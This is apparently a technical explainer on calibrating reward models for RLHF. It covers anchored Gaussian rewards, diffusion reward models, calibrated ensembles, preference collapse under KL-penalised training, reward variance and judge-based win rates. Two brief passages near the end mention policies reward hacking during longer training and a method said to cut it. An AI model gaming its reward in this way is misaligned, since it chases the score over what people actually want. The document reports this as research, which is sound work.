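The proposed solution adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to each response. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold, and the other records whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and we know what share of people would put each of two responses above 0 and what share would put it above 1.

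| | Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response 2 | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two shares determine both unknowns. To solve for them, convert each share to a z-score, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. For Response 1 the z-scores are 1 and −1, and for Response 2 they are 0.5 and −0.5. Then

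standard deviation = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z_low − z_high)

mean = low threshold + standard deviation × z_low

Both responses have the same average reward, but people disagree twice as much about Response 2. The model learns these shares from many individual anchor labels, just as it can learn vote shares from many single votes. The training loss is the log loss on the preference votes plus 0.1 times the log loss on the anchor labels.

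Existing preference datasets rarely have such labels, so the researchers generated them with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each scorer gave each response only one score, so the anchors contain no disagreement between people. The learned variance may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict the scorer. Ratings from many people would fit the theory better.

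The table shows results for models trained on vote shares, with the Skywork anchors in the last column. Each cell gives accuracy on RewardBench followed by the Brier score on PPE's human votes.

| Training data and parameters | Ordinary reward model | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7%, 0.248 | 48.1%, 0.246 | 67.0%, 0.247 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2%, 0.241 | 68.7%, 0.263 | 74.9%, 0.241 |
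| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1%, 0.276 | 65.7%, 0.275 | 71.6%, 0.254 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3%, 0.262 | 70.6%, 0.260 | 71.7%, 0.245 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6%, 0.234 | 78.3%, 0.233 | 82.9%, 0.228 |

Predicting a variance without anchors made little consistent difference. Anchors raised accuracy in every row and clearly improved the Brier score on HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. But with the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the ordinary reward model had a better Brier score on PPE (0.236 versus 0.244).

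Anchors may help mainly by passing on the judgments of a better model. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the researchers didn't test an ordinary reward model trained with the same extra labels. Anchored models also chose better responses in best-of-N sampling, according to the reward model used to judge quality. Fixing the scale can't by itself explain this improvement, because rescaling all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the order of the responses.

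In reinforcement learning, the anchored models avoided the rapid decline seen with the plain Gaussian model. In best-of-N sampling, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean led to better choices.

### Predicting the whole distribution

A Gaussian distribution has a single peak, so if half of people love a response and half hate it, the peak falls in the middle, at a reward nobody would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a model that can represent both groups.

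A frozen language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from a random value and removes noise in steps until it arrives at a reward. Repeating this from many random starting values gives a sample of possible rewards, whose distribution can have any number of peaks. The developer can use the average, the variance or a low percentile of the sample.

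One version was trained on 569,000 examples with explicit ratings on up to 19 qualities. Another was trained on 273,000 preference pairs, which have no reward values, so the researchers set a target of 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. They also included a Bradley-Terry loss. A pair that split people 60/40 gets the same targets as a unanimous one, so in this version two peaks can arise only if people chose some responses and rejected other, similar ones.

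The researchers report that the predicted distributions had more distinct peaks where human annotators disagreed more. This is encouraging, but a good distribution for each response doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a pair. Suppose half of people would give response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, while the other half would give A a 1 and B a 0. Everyone prefers A, but if we draw a reward for each response independently and count ties as half, A wins only 87.5% of the time. Gaussian reward models make the same independence assumption.

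### Ensembles that vote like people

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their votes. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the share of its members that give a response the higher reward equals the share of people who prefer it. Members can have different weights, so the ensemble's prediction for A is the total weight of the members that favor A. The average squared difference between these predictions and the true human vote shares measures how far the ensemble is from calibration.

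Even an ensemble of two models can do well on the four-pair example. The first model has a weight of 0.575 and always picks the popular response. The second has a weight of 0.425 and picks the popular response only on pairs 1 and 2. The ensemble therefore gives the popular response a probability of 100% on pairs 1 and 2 and 57.5% on pairs 3 and 4, for an average squared error of 0.011. No single model that answers only 0 or 1 can get below 0.101.

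Small ensembles can in principle match any population whose members' preferences follow consistent rewards. If we picked k people at random and gave each one a reward model with the same preferences, the ensemble would be like a small opinion poll. Its expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 members has an error of 0.01 or less. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can always do it, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore build the ensemble one member at a time:

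1. Train a reward model on the vote shares, using squared error as the loss.
2. On each pair, subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the observed vote share.
3. Train another reward model to predict these differences.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to minimise the squared error.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the error on held-out pairs stops falling.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the ensemble's first member votes for A. The ensemble then predicts 100%, so the difference between people's votes and the prediction is −0.4. The second member can output only values between 0 and 1, so training pushes it toward 0, which is a vote for B. Later members therefore concentrate on the pairs where the ensemble's prediction is furthest from people's votes.

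Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to get below the lowest error possible for any single model that answers 0 or 1. The ensembles therefore beat even a 0-or-1 model that always picks correctly, although their members made mistakes. Improvement slowed after about six members.

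A single reward model can also beat this floor if it reports probabilities, as Model B does. The researchers didn't compare their ensembles with the probabilities of one reward model trained on vote shares, so we don't know which predicts disagreement better. For a developer who needs only a probability for each pair, the single model is the better place to start, because each additional ensemble member requires another training run.

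An ensemble is more useful when the developer wants several distinct points of view. Each member can train a separate chatbot, and users can choose one or see answers from all of them. When asked which sport is the hardest to play, the third member's top-ranked answer included chess, while the first and fifth members had the same top-ranked answer, which featured ice skating and base jumping. An ensemble can also represent majority preferences that form a cycle, which a single reward model can't. In the earlier example of a cycle, three equally weighted members, one for each ranking, give the correct two-thirds share on every pair.

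As with any method that uses only vote shares, the ensemble's members may not match real groups of people. An ensemble that predicts the vote share for every pair correctly may still be wrong about how many people would rank a response first among three. Halpern and colleagues also note that matching public opinion may be the wrong aim on highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal can be safer.

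### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on what the evaluator found when comparing the model with people's votes.

| Problem | Remedy to try first | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Margins shrink on close pairs but are too large throughout | Temperature scaling | One vote per pair on held-out pairs |
| Margins are about the same on close and one-sided pairs | Training on single votes or vote shares | Votes on many varied pairs, plus repeated votes on a test set |
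| The model often picks the less popular response | Training on single votes or vote shares | Votes on many varied pairs |
| A judge's verdict changes when the responses swap places | Training with each pair in both orders | The same votes, with labels reversed for the swapped copies |
| The model can't tell indifference from strong, opposing preferences | Gaussian rewards with anchors | Votes on pairs, plus quality ratings of single responses from many people |
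| A response has both strong supporters and strong opponents | A diffusion reward model | Ratings of single responses from many people |
| Majority preferences form cycles, or the product needs several points of view | A pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several votes per pair |
| Predictions match the overall vote but not particular groups | A model that takes information about the voter as input | Votes with each voter's group or identity |

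## When ranking is enough and when probabilities matter

An overconfident preference model can be harmful or harmless, depending on whether a developer uses only the order of its rewards, the size of the margins between them, or the probabilities themselves.

| Use | What the developer needs from the model | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | The order of the rewards | Accuracy on the kind of responses it will choose among |
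| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model | The size of the margins | Whether margins shrink on close pairs, then a trial training run |
| Estimating one chatbot's head-to-head win rate against another | The average probability | The gap between predicted and human win rates |
| Deciding when to show two answers instead of one | The probability for each pair | Squared error against vote shares |

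### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the rewards matters. If three responses have rewards of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, and all three rewards are multiplied by ten, the first response still has the highest reward. Neither saturated confidence nor temperature scaling therefore changes which response is selected.

The strongest case for accuracy is that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Disagreement among people doesn't weaken this case much, because a system with no information about the user can do no better than show the more popular response.

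Accuracy below 100% is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which pairs the model got wrong. Suppose a reward model ranks four responses, which form six pairs. If it swaps only the best two, it gets five of the six pairs right but always picks the second-best response. If it swaps only the worst two, it has the same accuracy but always picks the best response. RewardBench 2 avoids this problem on most of its items by checking whether the top-scored response of four is correct.

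Scale matters again when a developer adds rewards from several models. If a helpfulness model's margins are ten times as large as a safety model's, the helpfulness model will determine nearly every choice.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the usual form of RLHF, the training algorithm looks for the language model that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

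The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The developer chooses the penalty weight β. The best solution has a simple form. For two responses A and B,

new odds of writing A = starting odds × exp(margin / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and β is 1, a reward margin of 0.405 in favor of A produces a model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. A margin of 4.6 produces one that writes A 99% of the time. If 60% of people prefer A, training with the first reward model matches that split, while training with the second nearly eliminates B.

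But developers rarely set β to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. Dividing the margin by 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model gives an extreme result. The table shows how often the trained model writes A.

| Share who prefer A | Correct margin | β = 1, equal starting odds | β = 0.1, equal starting odds | β = 0.1, starting odds 1 to 1,000 |
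|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 80% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In the fourth column, a saturated margin of 4.6 on a 60/40 pair makes little practical difference, because the calibrated margin already brings the probability of A to 98%. It matters much more in the last column, where the starting model almost never writes A. There, a calibrated margin leaves A rare, while a saturated one makes it almost certain. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage when it moves the model far from its starting behaviour to satisfy a preference that only a small majority holds.

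Developers can correct some overconfidence by tuning β, without knowing it. Only the ratio of margin to β affects the best solution, so a reward model whose margins are three times too large gives the same result at β = 3 as a calibrated one at β = 1. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best is in effect doing temperature scaling. Tuning β, like temperature scaling, can't help a model that gives close and one-sided pairs the same margin.

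The training algorithm can also discard the scale of the rewards. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the language model write a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The common version then divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, a margin of 0.405 therefore has the same effect on the language model as a margin of 4.6. In larger groups, only the relative spacing of the rewards matters.

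### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a pair of responses that splits people 51 to 49. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model always writes the more popular response, even if the reward model has the split exactly right. With the penalty, the trained model matches the reward model's split only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the starting model writes both responses equally often.

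The second condition almost never holds. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the starting model writes B nine times as often. With β at 1, the new odds of A are 1.5 × 1/9, so the trained model writes A only 14% of the time. If the starting model never writes A, no finite reward can change that. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually eliminates a minority preference.

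They checked how lopsided the starting odds are by drawing two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing how probable each one was. In most pairs, one response was far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Length may explain much of this, because a response's probability is a product with one factor per token, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

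Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, at least among responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. With β at 1, this reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. But at β = 0.1, the setting that best matched the reward model gave answers almost twice as long as standard RLHF did (256 tokens against 131) and scored worse on perplexity, a standard measure of fluency. The remedy also aims to match the reward model's split, so it helps only if that split matches people's.

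Later work mostly agrees that the training objective itself causes the collapse. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), the best solution tends to concentrate on one kind of answer under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the problem to maximising average reward, and argues that too little exploration or too weak a penalty doesn't fully explain it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small β is especially likely to cause collapse when the language model can't represent the ideal mix of answers.

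Slocum and colleagues divide the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety, so a developer can adjust variety separately. At one setting, the model reproduces the population's split, except for the influence of the starting model. In their experiments, performance was best somewhere between that setting and ordinary RLHF. They suggest that giving extra weight to the majority can help when disagreement is partly random error.

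A developer may not want to reproduce the split. If 60% of users prefer A and the chatbot writes A 60% of the time, a user gets their preferred answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If it always writes A, the probability is 60%. For a request with one practical purpose, such as a short summary, always giving the popular answer is better on average. When variety is itself the aim, reproducing the split is better. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality finds 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support for four policies. A chatbot that names the first policy 99% of the time misrepresents public opinion.

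### Does accuracy predict how well training goes?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models with equal accuracy train equally good chatbots, as they would if accuracy captured everything that matters. They trained ten reward models on preference data, each with a different share of labels flipped at random. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and measured how much worse a language model did by that standard when trained on one of the other nine instead.

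Accuracy predicted the outcome moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. The most informative test pairs for best-of-N compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the language model further toward responses with high rewards. These runs used no KL penalty, so they don't show how the trade-off between reward and penalty affects the result.

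Razin and colleagues identified one specific property that accuracy misses. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards across the responses that the language model currently writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such responses. If nearly all of them get the same reward, the algorithm has little to learn from. Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

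minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. A second theorem covers a simplified language model that has a separate adjustable score for every response. For any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model speeds up training by giving one good response a much higher reward than all the others. A third theorem shows that the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

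The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a larger reward model as the ground truth. Five reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its rewards to reduce variance.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 59–66% | 0.31–0.63 |
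| Perfect ranking, compressed rewards | 100% | 0.11 |
| The true standard | 100% | 0.26 |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed rewards raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained models even worked better than the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and could fall because of reward hacking.

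Neither study shows that calibration is the missing factor. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them, which removes the uniform overconfidence that temperature scaling would correct. They also report that scaling the rewards didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. High variance can conflict with calibration. If people are almost evenly divided over everything a language model writes, a calibrated reward model has small margins, and training will be slow. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins as one way to speed it up, but on evenly divided pairs this would make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

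### Direct tests of calibration

A direct test would train the same language model separately with two reward models that rank responses identically but differ in calibration. There is little evidence of this kind. In May 2026, Thies and colleagues still listed the effects of miscalibration on later training as future work. In the earlier runs in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, answers quickly got worse under majority-label rewards. This suggests that miscalibration may harm training, but the reward models in those runs differed in more than calibration.

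The closest test so far is *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve mathematics problems and changed only the source of the reward. Two of the sources were judges that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. Both were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, but one used ordinary next-word probabilities and the other used an added output layer trained for making decisions. The training used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the rewards affected the updates.

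| Reward | ECE during training | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Judge using next-word probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge with the decision layer | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The better-calibrated judge led to a gain 1.3 points larger, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, and Agnihotri and Kapoor call the comparison unresolved. Even a clear difference couldn't have been attributed to calibration alone, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked answers better. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, versus 52% for the other judge. Both judges had also received the same two-parameter calibration, so the experiment compares two ways of reading a judge's output, not a calibrated judge with an uncalibrated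 one. The decision layer is the product of the researchers' own company.

A second experiment used only problems that the starting model mostly failed. The better judge became overconfident on these, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of answers were correct. Training with this judge reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key. That gap could also be due to chance.

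Answers to mathematics problems are right or wrong, so none of this tests whether predicting a 60/40 split among people leads to a better chatbot. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) describes a related method by Singha that gives uncertain rewards less weight and cuts reward hacking by up to 93.6%. This result supports estimating uncertainty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either. For now, the argument for calibrated rewards in reinforcement learning is based mainly on the mathematics of the penalty, and developers would need a trial run to confirm any benefit.

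### Judging which of two chatbots is better

The case for probabilities is much clearer when a preference model replaces people in a head-to-head contest. Suppose chatbots X and Y answer 1,000 prompts, and on each prompt, 60% of people prefer X's answer. X's true win rate is 60%. A model that outputs only the majority's choice picks X every time and gives a win rate of 100%, even though its pairwise accuracy against majority labels is perfect. If a model instead predicts a 60% chance that a person prefers X on each prompt, averaging its predictions gives the correct win rate.

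Human votes are also all-or-nothing, but they don't have this problem. If a different randomly chosen person votes on each prompt, about 400 of the 1,000 will choose Y. The majority-only judge makes the same choice every time, so the minority never appears in the total. (Even a correct 60% can hide two groups with opposite tastes.)

A judge that always picks the answer most people prefer can name the wrong winner, which may be a bigger problem than exaggerating the better chatbot's lead. Suppose chatbot X's answers are slightly more popular than Y's on three prompts and much less popular on a fourth, perhaps because X made an obvious mistake. The judge would pick X on three of the four prompts, even though people could prefer Y's answers more often overall.

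| Prompt | Share who prefer X | Majority-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | X |
| 2 | 55% | X |
| 3 | 55% | X |
| 4 | 5% | Y |
| Win rate of X | 42.5% | 75% |

People prefer Y overall, but the judge gives X a comfortable victory without making a single mistake by the standard of pairwise accuracy.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested how well judges predict a real win rate. They took 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena on which people had compared two versions of Google's Gemma, 1.0 and 1.1. The judges were versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, because a Gemma judge might be biased towards Gemma models. People preferred Gemma 1.0 in 43.4% of comparisons. Six estimates from the judges ranged from 30.8% to 74.0%, with errors between 7 and 31 percentage points. Two of the six put Gemma 1.0 ahead.

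The researchers report that the judges they trained to match preference distributions came closer to the human win rate. With 900 votes, that rate has a standard error of under 2 points, so even the smallest error is too large to be explained by chance in the votes. But this is one contest between two models, and the errors mix two problems. A judge may be too confident, or it may favour the wrong answers, and temperature scaling can't correct the second problem.

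Errors on single pairs can cancel out in the average, so the main danger is an error that consistently favours one chatbot, for example because its answers are longer. An evaluator can correct for this by collecting human votes on a random sample of the prompts, averaging the vote minus the prediction, and adding the result to the judge's estimate. With 500 votes, the correction has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

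### Deciding when one answer isn't enough

Some products can show two answers side by side when people are likely to disagree. Suppose the system loses 1 point when it shows a single answer and the user would have preferred the other one, and loses 0.3 points whenever it shows both, because the user has more to read. The system should then show both whenever fewer than 70% of people prefer the more popular answer.

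We can apply this rule to the four pairs on which 95%, 80%, 60% and 55% of people prefer the more popular response. Model A always predicts 99%, Model B predicts the true share, Model C always predicts 51%, and Model D's margins are three times too large.

| Model | Pairs on which the system shows both | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.275 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 0.213 |
| C | All | 0.300 |
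| D | 4 | 0.238 |

All four models have perfect pairwise accuracy, but only Model B leads to the best decision on every pair. Model D would do as well if the developer raised the cutoff from 70% to 80%, because it still ranks the pairs correctly by how close they are. Changing the cutoff wouldn't fix Models A and C, because each assigns the same probability to every pair. The same reasoning applies to a system that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

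### Why head-to-head win rate deserves its place

Zhang and Ranganath offer the strongest theoretical defence of win rate. They use two conditions to determine which ways of scoring a response-writing model are consistent with preference data alone.

The first condition, preference-consistency, applies to the simplest contest, in which the model and its opponent each give one response to the same prompt. The score must rise whenever a larger share of people prefer the model's response. Without this condition, a model could score well by writing responses that people dislike.

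The second, prevalence-consistency, requires each case to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If 70% of prompts are about cooking and 30% about law, the overall score must be 0.7 times the cooking score plus 0.3 times the law score. The same must hold for the mix of responses the model writes and the mix its opponent writes.

Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

score = average of h(p)

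Here p is the share of people who prefer the model's response to the opponent's, and h is any increasing function of p. The score averages h(p) over prompts and both models' responses. If h(p) is p, the score is the head-to-head win rate. If h(p) is the logarithm of the odds and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the score is the model's average reward minus the opponent's.

The choice of h can change the winner. Suppose one chatbot beats an opponent 60% of the time on every prompt, while another beats it 99% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 59.5%, but the second has much higher average log odds, 1.60 against 0.41. The theorem therefore narrows the choice to a family of scores, not a single score, and it doesn't rule out scores that use other information, such as whether an answer is true.

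The theorem is about scoring models that write responses, so none of this supports pairwise accuracy as the main measure of a preference model. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs isn't a valid score even for models that write responses, because it fails the second condition.

The theorem also shows why probabilities matter. An evaluator who replaces human voters with a preference model must get p from the model's predictions. If the model predicts only which response the majority prefers, the evaluator is in effect using an h that equals 0 when p is below 50% and 1 when it is above. This h has the same value at 55% and 95%, so the resulting win rate fails the first condition.
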